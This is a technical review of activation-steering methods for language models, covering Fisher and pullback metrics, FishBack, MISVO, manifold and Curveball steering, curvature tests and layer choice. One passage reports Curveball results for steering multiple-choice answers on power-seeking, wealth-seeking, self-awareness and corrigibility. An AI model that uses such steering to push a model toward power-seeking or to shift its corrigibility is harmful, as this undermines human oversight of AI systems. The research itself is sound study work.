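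The first part is the KL divergence for the paired tokens' total probability, which changes from $m_0$ to *m*. The second measures changes in which pairs are likely, such as a shift from "run" to "eat". Only $D_{\text{off}}$ enters the reported results. Wang and colleagues' reason is that paired tokens have a small share of the probability throughout their evaluation. But their selection rule requires the top three tokens, all paired, to have a total probability of at least 0.7, so $D_{\text{off}}$ has a weight of at most 0.3 at the start.

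If a step cuts the paired tokens' total probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and scales up every other token's probability by the same factor, the first part of the sum is 0.33, but the reported score is zero. In the toy model, the score is zero for every step because only one token is outside the pair, so it would miss the probability that the flat step takes from that third token. Including the missing parts could make FishBack's advantage larger or smaller. The three measures used for dual steering cover the missing parts, but only at the final representation.

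The score also covers only a single next token. A researcher who wants a model to be more truthful or less repetitive needs to know the effect on a whole answer, and a concept like truthfulness doesn't come in neat token pairs. Wang and colleagues argue that testing three concepts, all inflections of English verbs, is enough because they have proved that the flat step never has a lower penalty than the optimum for any concept. The proof applies to the total penalty for small steps, and doesn't cover the off-target part at practical step sizes. It also leaves open how large the gain is for another concept, which depends on how the new *q* is spread over the spectrum, and three verb inflections are a narrow sample of possible covectors.

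### Cases that drop out

Each comparison includes only cases where both methods reach the target. ActAdd often fails at early layers of GPT-2 Small, so its comparison with FishBack includes only the cases where ActAdd works relatively well, and the ratio probably understates FishBack's advantage.

On Qwen3-8B, the ablation reaches only 23 to 36 per cent of targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68 to 75 per cent for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 therefore describes a minority of cases, and its value for the others is unknown.

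Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the flat direction advancing too slowly towards the concept, which fits poorly with their own construction. The directions in both runs have the same component along *q*, so to first order they raise the score at the same rate, and a line search sets each method's step size separately. The correction is perpendicular to *q*, so it can help only through higher-order effects, such as keeping the activation where the gradient remains informative. The same ablation also reaches nearly every target on Llama-3-8B, so the cause must be specific to Qwen3-8B.

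### Using the output metric at an earlier layer

Leaving the Jacobian out of the metric and using *H*, the softmax Fisher information, directly at an earlier layer can give a worse steering direction than the flat step. In the toy model, two layers below the output, the direction *H*⁻¹*q* gives 0.117ρ², which is worse than the flat step's 0.110ρ². *H* measures sensitivity to the two numbers after the layers have stretched one and shrunk the other, so it corrects for the wrong sensitivities at the earlier layer.

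Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with the same covector and fixed component, changing only the metric. On GPT-2 Small, steering with *H* caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as steering with *G*, depending on the layer. On Qwen3-8B, the ratios were 1.41 to 3.56. All these differences were significant, although each Qwen figure is based on 12 to 22 cases. On Llama-3-8B, only 5 to 18 cases per layer remained, too few for a conclusion.

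The reason differs between the models. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, *H*⁻¹*q* is almost parallel to *q*, with median cosines of 0.90 to 0.95, so using *H* is nearly the same as flat steering. On GPT-2 Small, using *H* does change the direction, but at three of the four layers the result is worse than flat steering, as in the toy model.

Wang and colleagues report a success rate in reaching targets of 98 to 100 per cent for FishBack in this test, but only 68 to 75 per cent in their main results for Qwen3-8B. The two sets of runs must differ in some way that Wang and colleagues don't explain.

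### How far the direction can be trusted

The main evidence for large steps comes from Wang and colleagues' study of small synthetic models. In those models, the direction from *G* stayed close to the exact best direction well beyond the radius of the error bound. Across the study's 900 cases, flat steering changed the output by a median of 1.82 times as much as steering along the direction from *G*. This ratio tended to be larger for metrics with a higher condition number (rank correlation 0.50).

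These steps were long only compared with a very cautious bound. Each raised the concept score by 0.1, which for a logistic probe raises the concept probability from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Going from 30 to 90 per cent requires raising the score by about 3, thirty times as much. The study supports using the direction for a single short step and then recomputing it, but provides little evidence about making the whole change at once.

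### Independent tests and rival methods

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, comes closest to an independent test. It compares the predicted divergence, ½δ*h*ᵀ*G*δ*h*, with the measured one in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The 11 models come from six families and have 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence has a median of 1.000 and ranges from 0.948 to 1.224. This strongly supports the divergence formula for small steps, in more kinds of model than FishBack covers.

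The preprint also reports that a measure of how unevenly directions affect the output predicts the advantage over flat control, with no fitted parameters. If this holds up, researchers could tell in advance whether the metric is worth computing. FishBack solves for a new direction on every prompt, whereas the preprint's method averages the metric over reference prompts, and the resulting updates are reported to carry over to unseen ones. The preprint reports up to a hundredfold less off-target change across steering, knowledge editing, fine-tuning and other tasks. That figure is a maximum, so it can't be compared with FishBack's medians.

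Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the same geometry without a concept probe. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector $u_t$ to the final representation at each position *t* of a response. It samples several responses, scores them with a reward function and updates each vector by

$$u_t\leftarrow u_t+\eta\,(g_t-\mu\bar F_tu_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the estimated gradient of the reward, $\bar F_t$ is the average softmax Fisher information at that position, μ sets the strength of the penalty and η is the step size.

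The method never inverts a matrix. The first update starts from zero, where the penalty has no effect, so it is an ordinary flat gradient step. As the vector grows, the penalty limits its growth most in the sensitive directions. If the gradient stayed constant and the updates continued indefinitely, the vector would converge to $\bar F_t^{-1}g_t/\mu$, which has the same form as the optimal steering step. Stopping early acts much like a ridge, because it limits how far the vector moves in insensitive directions.

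Entesari and colleagues also consider whole responses, which FishBack's evaluation does not. A change at one token alters the text that follows, and therefore the later distributions. They prove that the simple penalty still has the correct gradient to first order when the vectors are small and the response has a fixed length. The error grows with the square of the vectors' size, so the proof does not guarantee an accurate gradient for strong steering.

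The tests used human-preference and coding tasks on four models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, with coherence and diversity similar to choosing the best of many unsteered responses. The reward is measured on the best response found at any point during the search, so it depends on the sampling and the optimiser as well as on the metric. The results show that a Fisher penalty can be practical for steering whole responses. They do not show whether *G* finds good directions at earlier layers, because MISVO works only at the final representation, where no Jacobian is needed.

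## Choosing a path for a large change

The best direction calculated at an activation is exact only for a small step. Changing the answer from "Monday" to "Thursday" takes a large step, and the Jacobian and the token probabilities both change along the way, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway. The alternative is to choose a whole path instead of a single direction.

Each point on this path requires a separate run of the network, in which the researcher sets the activation to that point and runs the remaining layers. If the researcher needs only the end point and already knows it, the path doesn't affect the result. The path matters when the researcher wants the intermediate points, such as a slightly stronger version of a trait, or has to find the end point by taking many small steps. FishBack finds its end point this way. Each step is meant to add little length,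 as measured at the current activation, but the steps together may not form the shortest path.

### Length and geodesics

A path π(*t*) starts at one activation when *t* = 0 and reaches another when *t* = 1. Its length under a metric *G* is

$$\int_0^1\left(v^\top G\,v\right)^{1/2}dt,\qquad v=\frac{d\pi}{dt}$$

where *v* is the rate of change of the activation along the path and *G* is the metric at the current point. Under the pullback metric, this length counts every change in the output along the way, including changes that later points undo. The KL divergence between the first and last outputs is the same for every path.

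At constant speed, a geodesic satisfies

$$\frac{dv_k}{dt}+\sum_{i,j}\Gamma^k_{ij}\,v_iv_j=0,\qquad \Gamma^k_{ij}=\tfrac12\sum_l (G^{-1})_{kl}\left(\partial_iG_{jl}+\partial_jG_{il}-\partial_lG_{ij}\right)$$

This equation is awkward to use with a pullback metric because it contains the inverse of *G*, which may not exist unless a ridge term is added, and derivatives of *G*, which involve the network's second derivatives. In practice, researchers replace the path with a few dozen points, add up the lengths of the segments between them, and move the points until the total stops falling.

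### Flat, density and pullback metrics

Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering as a choice between three metrics, each with its own geodesics.

| Metric | Formula | Where travel is cheap | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $I$ | Equally cheap everywhere | Two end points |
| Density | $(\alpha e^{-E(h)}+\beta)^{-1}I$ | Where natural activations are common | Recorded activations and an estimate of their density |
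| Pullback | $J_F^\top g_yJ_F+\varepsilon I$ | Where the chosen output changes little | The model, an output to watch and Jacobians along the path |

In the density metric, $e^{-E(h)}$ is proportional to the density of natural activations at *h*, and α and β are positive constants. In the pullback metric, *F* maps the activation to the chosen output, $J_F$ is the Jacobian of *F*, and $g_y$ measures distances between outputs. When $g_y$ comes from the Hellinger distance, the pullback metric is the same as the softmax-based metric *G* up to a constant factor, apart from the ridge and the choice of output.

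The weekdays show how the density metric works. Their average activations form a nearly circular loop. With seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The straight line between them is 1.95 radii long, while the route round the circle is 2.69 radii. But the midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 radii from the centre, far from the activations for any weekday.

Suppose the density is 1 on the circle and 0 inside it, and α = 1. If β is 0.01, the metric multiplies lengths by about 1 on the circle and 10 inside it. The route round the circle then has length 2.7, and the straight line has length 19.5. If β is 2, the lengths are 1.55 and 1.38, so the straight line is shorter. The constants therefore determine whether a geodesic follows the data.

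At each activation, the density metric is a multiple of the identity, so it gives the same best direction for a small step as the flat metric. It can still bend a long path towards regions where activations are common. The pullback metric can do this too, and it can also correct the direction of a small step.

### Following a curve through natural activations

Wurgaft and colleagues tested paths through natural activations on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model to add a small number to a weekday, month, letter or age. They worked at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, and fitted a curve for each task.

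1. Record the activation for every question (49 for weekdays, 909 for ages) and keep its components along the 64 directions in which these activations vary most, its principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the averages. It closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.
4. Fit a second curve in the same way through the square roots of the average output probabilities.

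To steer between two answers, they took 50 points along the activation curve, inserted each into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. They call this manifold steering, and compared it with steering along a straight line between the two answers' average activations.

Their score measures how far the outputs stray from the output curve. For an output *p* and the nearest point *q* on the curve, the Bhattacharyya distance is

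$$d_{\mathrm{BC}}(p,q)=-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$$

The score is the sum of this distance over the 50 points, so lower is better.

| Task | Fitted curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The fitted curve does about 2.8 times better on average, and each difference is significant at p < 0.001. The absolute differences vary more. The overlap, which is the sum inside the logarithm, is 1 for identical distributions. On weekdays, the curve's score of 0.34 corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.993 per point, and the straight line's score of 0.93 to an overlap of 0.982, so even the straight line stays fairly close to natural outputs on average. On ages, the gap is much larger, with typical overlaps of 0.90 for the curve and 0.76 for the line.

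Along the fitted curve, probability also moves through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while along the straight line it can jump between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes have more probability than any single answer.

However, the straight-line and fitted-curve runs differ in more than their path. The straight-line runs replace all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the fitted-curve runs replace only the 64 principal components and keep the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the straight line's unnatural outputs may therefore come from overwriting information specific to the prompt. Testing a straight line through the same 64 components would separate the effect of the path from the effect of overwriting.

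What counts as "natural" also depends on the fitted output curve. An even mixture of Tuesday and Wednesday lies near the curve because the spline connects neighbouring days, while an even mixture of Tuesday and Thursday does not. This standard is sensible when the goal is to move through the days in order, but when the goal is to replace one answer with another, it penalises a mixture that may be harmless.

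Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances along the two curves and found correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.89. They conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. For letters and ages, much of this agreement may come from the fitting. Both splines pass through the answers in the order the researchers supplied, so distance along either one grows with the number of answers passed. Repeating the test with the answers scrambled would show how high the correlation gets without any real match.

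The approach extends to surfaces. In one experiment, researchers assigned words to a 5 × 5 grid and had the model read a long random walk among them. A surface fitted to the model's activations let them control horizontal and vertical position separately. In another experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday. The model was less certain for larger additions, and the weekday loops for different ranges of additions stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three loops kept the days in order, and the outputs became more uncertain with each loop. A researcher could therefore change the answer and the model's confidence separately, at least for this kind of question.

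### Do the density and pullback geometries coincide?

Wurgaft and colleagues then worked in the opposite direction. They took 20 target distributions from a path along the output curve and searched for an activation path that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and adjusted 10 control points within the first 32 principal components to minimize the squared Hellinger distance between the outputs and the targets. They used an R² score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely each resulting path followed the fitted activation curve.

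| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimised paths bend towards the natural activations, even though the search started from a straight line and the loss had no term for closeness to those activations. This is evidence that, in these tasks, an orderly sequence of outputs usually requires activations like those that produce the outputs naturally.

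Several choices make the match look closer than it may be. The search used only the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. The R² score ignores any part of the optimised path that lies outside the directions the fitted path uses. For three of the tasks, the researchers also penalised activations of unusual length, because the search could otherwise drift towards a shortcut with very long activations. The pullback metric does not prevent such shortcuts, since it assigns almost no length to directions that leave the output unchanged.

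Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the density and pullback metrics lead to approximately the same paths. But they fixed the sequence of outputs in advance, using a curve fitted to natural outputs, and did not minimise length under the pullback metric or solve the geodesic equation. The unrestricted geodesic can be quite different from a path constrained in this way.

Suppose a model can answer Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05. In Hellinger distance, the shortest path from Monday to Wednesday is 0.76 long. The paths from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday are each just as long, so going through Tuesday doubles the length to 1.52. The midpoint of the direct path gives Monday and Wednesday a probability of 0.47 each and Tuesday 0.07. The distance between outputs doesn't depend on the order of the days, except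 through the small probabilities that a model gives to neighbouring answers. If some activations can produce such a mixture, which Wurgaft and colleagues would count as unnatural, a pullback geodesic will tend to go through it.

Their own experiment shows this with a small video model that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car climbs out of a valley. When they chose the unrestricted shortest path between two outputs as the target, the optimised activation path left the fitted curve. As they pushed the target towards natural outputs, the activation path returned to the curve. With a natural target, its average distance from the curve was 0.29, compared with 2.22 for a straight line. Part of this agreement follows from their method, because they calculated the "output" from the activation's distances to points on the fitted activation curve.

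The evidence suggests that if we restrict the outputs to a natural sequence, the activations that produce it tend to be natural too. It doesn't show that the two geometries coincide, because the restriction adds information about natural behaviour that the pullback metric doesn't contain.

### Learning the metric without labelled prompts

A spline needs labelled prompts and a known order of answers. Oozeer and colleagues wanted to avoid both, and to avoid computing Jacobians through the language model at every point. They train an encoder, a small network φ that turns an activation into a short list of numbers, so that

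$$\lVert\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\rVert\approx d_H(p_i,p_j)$$

for pairs of prompts, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's outputs over the answer tokens and "other". Distances between codes then approximate distances between outputs, and the encoder's Jacobian gives a substitute for the pullback metric, $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi+\varepsilon I$. Training takes about a thousand prompts per task. Nobody has to label the prompts, but somebody has to list the answer tokens. Their tests also used labelled class averages as the end points.

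Each path has 50 segments and starts as a straight line. An optimiser then moves the interior points to shorten

$$L=\sum_{k}\sqrt{\lVert J_\varphi(\pi_k)\Delta_k\rVert^2+\varepsilon\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the step from point *k* to the next. At each iteration, the optimiser recomputes the metric but treats it as constant when calculating which way to move the points. This saves a great deal of computation, but it leaves out the benefit of moving a point to a place where the metric is smaller.

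A path that has stopped changing under this method is not necessarily a geodesic. In the map example, the metric is the same at every point on the straight line between the two towns at 60° north. With the metric held constant, the pulls on each point cancel, so the path stays on the 60th parallel and never moves toward the route over the pole.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the encoder on the same four kinds of task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, again at layer 28. The table gives the Bhattacharyya distance from natural outputs, where lower is better, and the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

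| Task | Distance: straight line | Distance: spline | Distance: encoder | Target probability: line and spline | Target probability: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The encoder's path stays closest to natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but it does worse than both baselines on letters and ages.

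The last two columns can't be used to judge the metric, because the optimiser holds the end points fixed and the probability at the end therefore can't depend on the route. The difference must come from how the methods insert an activation. The line and the spline replace 64 components, while the encoder's path replaces all 4,096 numbers. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of the encoder's advantage in reaching the target, but they did not test a straight line that replaces all 4,096 numbers. They also trained 15 other encoders for weekdays that worked within the 64 components, and all scored almost exactly the same as the straight line, which also suggests that the number of components replaced has a large effect.

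When both methods are restricted to the same 64 components, the spline's advantage over the straight line disappears on weekdays and reverses on months and ages. But neither method steers well in this version of the benchmark. On weekdays, only about 4 to 5 per cent of the points give a weekday as the most probable next token, which is too few to show which path moves better between weekdays. This is enough reason to repeat the original experiment with matched components, but not yet to reject it.

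On the weekday task, Oozeer and colleagues also compare the encoder's metric with the exact pullback metric. Both metrics gave a distance of 0.0085, and the paths differed on average by 0.2 per cent of the distance between the end points. The exact metric took about three GPU-minutes per pair of answers, and the encoder about 30 seconds. The agreement between the paths would strongly support the encoder if both had bent substantially, but two paths that stayed close to their initial straight line would agree just as well. The preprint is also inconsistent about this comparison, since elsewhere it leaves the exact metric for future work.

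Oozeer and colleagues say the scores on letters and ages are poor partly because the baselines barely steer and so stay near their natural starting outputs. The geometry suggests another reason. On ages, the encoder's path passes through only 14 per cent of the ages in between, compared with 95 per cent for the spline. Its output path is 1.10 long in Hellinger distance, very close to 1.11, the length of the shortest possible path between two outputs with no overlap. The output probably goes almost directly from one age to another through mixtures, as in the three-day example. If so, the encoder is approximating the pullback metric correctly, and this lowers its score.

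### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) curves the path without using the model's outputs. It describes each activation with polynomial features, which are products of the activation's components. For an activation with two components, *x* and *y*, the degree-two features include *x*², *xy* and *y*². The circle *x*² + *y*² = 1 is curved in the original space, but its equation is linear in these features. A straight step in the feature space can therefore correspond to a curved path through the activations.

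With thousands of components, there are far too many products to list. Kernel principal component analysis avoids listing them by working with the similarities

$$k(x,y)=(x\cdot y+\gamma)^p,\qquad p=2\text{ or }3$$

between pairs of activations. Steering then takes four steps.

1. Find the main directions of variation in the new coordinates, using activations from examples with and without the behaviour.
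2. Subtract the average of one group from the average of the other to get a direction.
3. Convert the current activation to the new coordinates and move it along that direction.
4. Convert the result back approximately, and add the part of the original activation that the new coordinates did not capture.

The same step in the new coordinates changes each activation by a different amount and in a different direction. With *p* = 1, the method reduces to steering with ordinary principal components.

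Raval and colleagues compared it with the ordinary difference of averages on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They took four behaviours from multiple-choice questions. The table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Llama: Curveball | Llama: linear | Phi: Curveball | Phi: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
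| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Curveball beats linear steering in seven of these eight comparisons, but on Phi the linear method hardly works for any of the four multiple-choice behaviours, so the baseline there is very weak. On open-ended answers that a language model scored for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, Curveball wins only three of eight comparisons, with one tie. On Llama, for example, linear steering raises the rudeness score by 85.7 points and Curveball by 26.1. These scores measure only how strongly the behaviour appears, not how much steering harms the rest of the output.

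The link to curvature is clearer in artificial data. Raval and colleagues placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes and steered from one group towards the other. The two methods performed similarly on nearly flat surfaces, but on the most curved ones, the points steered with Curveball ended up about three times closer to the data. Whether this explains the results on language models depends on how curved their activations are.

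### How curved are the activations?

To measure this, Raval and colleagues trained groups of variational autoencoders on activations for four behaviours. They divided the length of the shortest curved path between two codes by the straight-line distance between them. Many of the ratios were well above 1, which they interpret as evidence against a linear geometry.

However, the ratio as they define it mixes units. It divides the curved length, measured with a metric pulled back from activation space, by the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's code. If a linear decoder doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 for every pair, even with no curvature. A linear decoder that stretched some directions more than others would give a range of ratios. The metric also adds length where the autoencoders disagree. Comparing the curved length with the straight path's length under the same metric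 would be a better test.

Another way to measure curvature is to carry an arrow round a closed loop without turning it. On a flat page, the arrow comes back pointing the same way. On a globe, an arrow carried from the North Pole to the equator, along a quarter of it and back to the pole returns rotated by 90 degrees. This rotation is called holonomy. For a small loop, the rotation divided by the enclosed area measures the surface's curvature.

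*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) applied this to Gemma 2 2B. Richards pulled the flat metric at the output of layer 13 back to the output of layer 12, then drew small loops around modified versions of 390 activations from Wikipedia text. Some loops lay in planes spanned by two features that a sparse autoencoder marked as active at that point, while the control loops lay in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. Before looking at the data, Richards registered the prediction that the active planes would have more holonomy, because curvature might be concentrated in meaningful directions.

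They had about 26 per cent less, a difference of −0.294 on the logarithmic scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.440 to −0.149). This is the opposite of the predicted direction, and because the analysis was registered, selective reporting is unlikely to explain it.

The cause is less clear. Richards chose the most strongly active pair of features for each active plane, so activation strength could matter more than meaning. To compare planes at equal magnitudes, Richards also moved the loops' centres, typically by 11 to 14 times the loop's radius, so the loops didn't circle the original activations. In a later check, differences in the distortion of the carried arrows accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane, so part of the effect may come from the measuring method.

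The result is a reason to doubt that steering along meaningful directions needs curved paths more than steering along other directions does. But it covers only one step between neighbouring layers, not the effect on the output. It also doesn't apply to the weekday loop. A straight line cuts across that loop because the loop bends, but a one-dimensional curve has no holonomy of its own, however sharply it bends.

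*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* is based on a third idea, that activations lie near a sphere. The similarity of their lengths is weak evidence that spherical geometry is useful. If a vector's 4,096 components were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, its length would vary by only about 1 per cent. Lengths would also cluster if all activations shared a large average vector. A fair test would subtract the average and compare the remaining lengths with those of random vectors that have the same covariance. With a participation rank of 50, for example, the random lengths would vary by about 10 per cent, so a much narrower spread in the real activations would be informative.

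Even if activations do lie near a sphere, the practical difference between following an arc and following a straight line may be small. The straight line between two activations of equal length passes through the same directions as the arc. Its points are just closer to the origin, by 13 per cent at the midpoint for activations 60 degrees apart. The later layers normalise their inputs, which largely removes this difference from what they compute. The skip connections still carry the shorter activation forward, so the later layers' outputs make up a somewhat larger share of the total. A sphere also does not encode the order of the days, so the arc from Monday to Thursday need not pass near Tuesday.

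### Choosing a path

For most purposes, a straight line is the sensible starting point. It doesn't require fitting a geometry, and running the model at a dozen points along the line shows whether the intermediate outputs are strange. A curved path adds nothing if the researcher only wants to replace one answer with another and the end point works.

A curve is worth fitting when the intermediate values matter and have a known order, as with ages, dates or levels of confidence. It needs examples covering the whole range, because a spline through sparse averages can take almost any path between them. Nobody has yet established what the right curve would be for refusal or flattery, or whether one exists, and Wurgaft and colleagues name both as open cases.

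The pullback metric suits a different goal: changing the output as little as possible along the path. It needs no labels, but the path may pass through mixtures of the two answers. If mixtures are unacceptable, the researcher can specify the sequence of outputs and optimise the activations to match it, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. A learned encoder takes less computation per path but needs training for each task, and the only reported check against the exact metric covers the seven days of the week at one late layer.

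The control for any curved path should be a straight line that has the same end points and replaces the same components of the activation. Curveball has no fixed end point, so a fair comparison uses a straight path with equal behavioural effect and separately measures the damage to the rest of the output.

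## Choosing the layer at which to intervene

A researcher has to choose a layer before calculating a steering direction or path. The obvious rule is to choose the layer where steering has the most effect. "Most effect" has at least four meanings, which can favour different layers.

### Four meanings of "most effect"

The phrase can refer to sensitivity, meaning how much a random step changes the output. Activations at some layers are much longer than at others, so the step should be a fixed fraction *s* of the activation's length. The expected change is then

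$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]\approx \frac{s^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}{2d}$$

Rescaling a layer's activations doesn't change this quantity, because tr(*G*) and ‖*h*‖² change by reciprocal factors. One can measure it by adding random steps of about one per cent of the activation's length and averaging the resulting KL divergence. If the activations share a large common component, the typical distance between two activations is a better unit than their length.

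People who steer models usually care more about side effects. They can compare layers' side effects by steering the same prompts to the same concept probability at each layer and recording the off-target divergence.

Layers also differ in how much correcting the flat metric helps, measured as the off-target divergence of flat steering divided by that of corrected steering at the same layer. A high ratio doesn't make a layer a good place to steer. Suppose flat steering causes a divergence of 0.10 at one layer and corrected steering causes 0.05, while at another layer both cause 0.03. The ratio is 2 at the first layer and 1 at the second, but the second is the better choice because steering there causes less divergence.

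Finally, steering may succeed more often at one layer than at another. The success rate is the share of all combinations of prompt and target in which steering reaches the target within a fixed number of steps or a fixed total length.

The three-token model with two linear layers shows how these measures can disagree. The concept score is again the log-odds of the first token against the second. The activation is zero, so the table uses fixed step lengths instead of fractions of the activation's length.

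| | Two layers before the output | One layer before | Final representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change from a random step of length *r* | 0.285*r*² | 0.139*r*² | 0.111*r*² |
| Least cost of raising the score by ρ | 0.083ρ² | 0.083ρ² | 0.083ρ² |
| Flat step's cost relative to the least | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Score change from a flat step of length 1 | 2.26 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Score change from an optimal step of length 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

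The earliest layer is the most sensitive and benefits most from the correction. The minimum penalty for steering is the same at every layer. If the step length is limited, flat steering has the largest effect at the earliest layer, while optimal steering has the largest effect at the last.

### Why the least cost is the same at every layer

The tie in the table holds whenever the remaining layers have an invertible Jacobian. Substituting *q* = *J*ᵀβ and *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ* gives

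$$q^\top G^{-1}q=\beta^\top J\left(J^{-1}H^{-1}J^{-\top}\right)J^\top\beta=\beta^\top H^{-1}\beta$$

The result doesn't contain *J*, so it doesn't depend on the layer. In the toy model it is 6 at all three places, so the least cost is ρ²/12.

This is because, when *J* is invertible, a step at the earlier layer can produce any small change in the final representation λ. Every layer can therefore produce the smallest change in λ that raises the score by ρ.

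If *J* loses rank at a layer, no step there can produce certain changes in λ. By the layer-by-layer recursion, *J* at one layer is *J* at the next layer multiplied by one more matrix, so a step at the later layer can produce any change in λ that a step at the earlier layer can. Moving the intervention back a layer can therefore raise the minimum cost but can't lower it.

In a transformer, the Jacobian of the final normalisation is rank-deficient, so steering the normalisation's output, λ, can achieve the same target effect with less change to the output distribution than steering before it. The layers before the normalisation all require the same change as one another, provided that each layer's Jacobian is invertible.

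This result follows from the second-order formula, not from an experiment. Wang and colleagues' tables compare side effects as ratios between methods at the same layer, so they can't show whether the lowest achievable side effect is equal across layers.

The identity is also a check on the code. For a given prompt and concept, *q*ᵀ*G*⁻¹*q* should be about the same at every layer. If it gets smaller towards the input, the layers may be losing rank, or the approximation of *G* may omit directions that matter. Rounding can also make the values differ when *G* is badly conditioned.

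### Why layers differ in practice

Two layers may have the same least cost but require steps of different lengths to achieve it. In the toy model, the optimal step is 0.71ρ long at the final representation and 2.01ρ long two layers earlier. In a non-linear network, the longer step would make the local formula less reliable.

Regularisation also breaks the tie between layers, because the ridge term ε*I* penalises the step's length at the steered layer. With ε = 0.1, the cost at the toy model's final representation is still 0.083ρ². Two layers earlier it rises to 0.104ρ², most of the way to the flat step's 0.110ρ², but the step there is only 0.50ρ long, a quarter of the length of the exact optimum.

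Some methods, such as ITI, can change activations only along certain directions. In the first version of their preprint, Wang and colleagues split the inefficiency of such a method into two parts. The first comes from using the wrong metric within the available directions, and a better metric can remove it. The second comes from the restriction itself, so changing the metric doesn't remove it. This second part can differ between layers because the attention heads at each layer write to different directions.

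The derivation also assumes that the researcher edits the position whose next-token prediction is being measured. An edit at an earlier token affects that prediction only through attention in later layers, so it has no effect if made after the last layer. For such edits, an early layer can be better than a late one.

The layer also affects how an edit changes later text. An edit at layer 8 changes what later positions receive from the edited position through attention at layer 9 and above. An edit after the last layer affects later text only by changing which token comes next.

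Most steering methods don't use the optimal step anyway. They add a fixed vector *v*, and the local cost of raising the score by ρ is then

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\cdot\frac{(Jv)^\top H(Jv)}{(\beta\cdot Jv)^2}$$

This quantity varies between layers, unlike the minimum. A researcher can estimate it without computing a Jacobian by adding a small multiple of *v* at each layer, measuring the KL divergence and the change in score, and dividing the divergence by the square of the score change. Steering at the layer with the lowest result changes the output least for a given change in concept score, at least for small steps along that vector.

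### FishBack's results by layer

Wang and colleagues report how many comparisons at each layer showed a statistically significant advantage for FishBack. Each layer has up to 18 comparisons, because they compared FishBack with six competitors (five existing methods and the flat-metric ablation) on three verb inflections. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of targets that each method reached.

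| Model | Layer | Significant comparisons | FishBack | Flat ablation | CAA | ActAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 13 |
| | 6 | 14 of 16 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| | 9 | 16 of 18 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| | 11 | 18 of 18 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 98 | 98 | 56 | 29 |
| | 16 | 10 of 18 | 100 | 99.8 | 62 | 42 |
| | 24 | 1 of 18 | 99.7 | 100 | 87 | 53 |
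| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 75 | 36 | 55 | 52 |
| | 18 | 18 of 18 | 68 | 23 | 52 | 49 |
| | 27 | 2 of 18 | 69 | 23 | 54 | 46 |

On the two larger models, FishBack's advantage nearly disappears three quarters of the way through the layers. On GPT-2 Small, the count rises with depth and is 16 of 18 at layer 9, which is also three quarters of the way through. Relative depth alone therefore can't explain why the advantage shrinks on the larger models.

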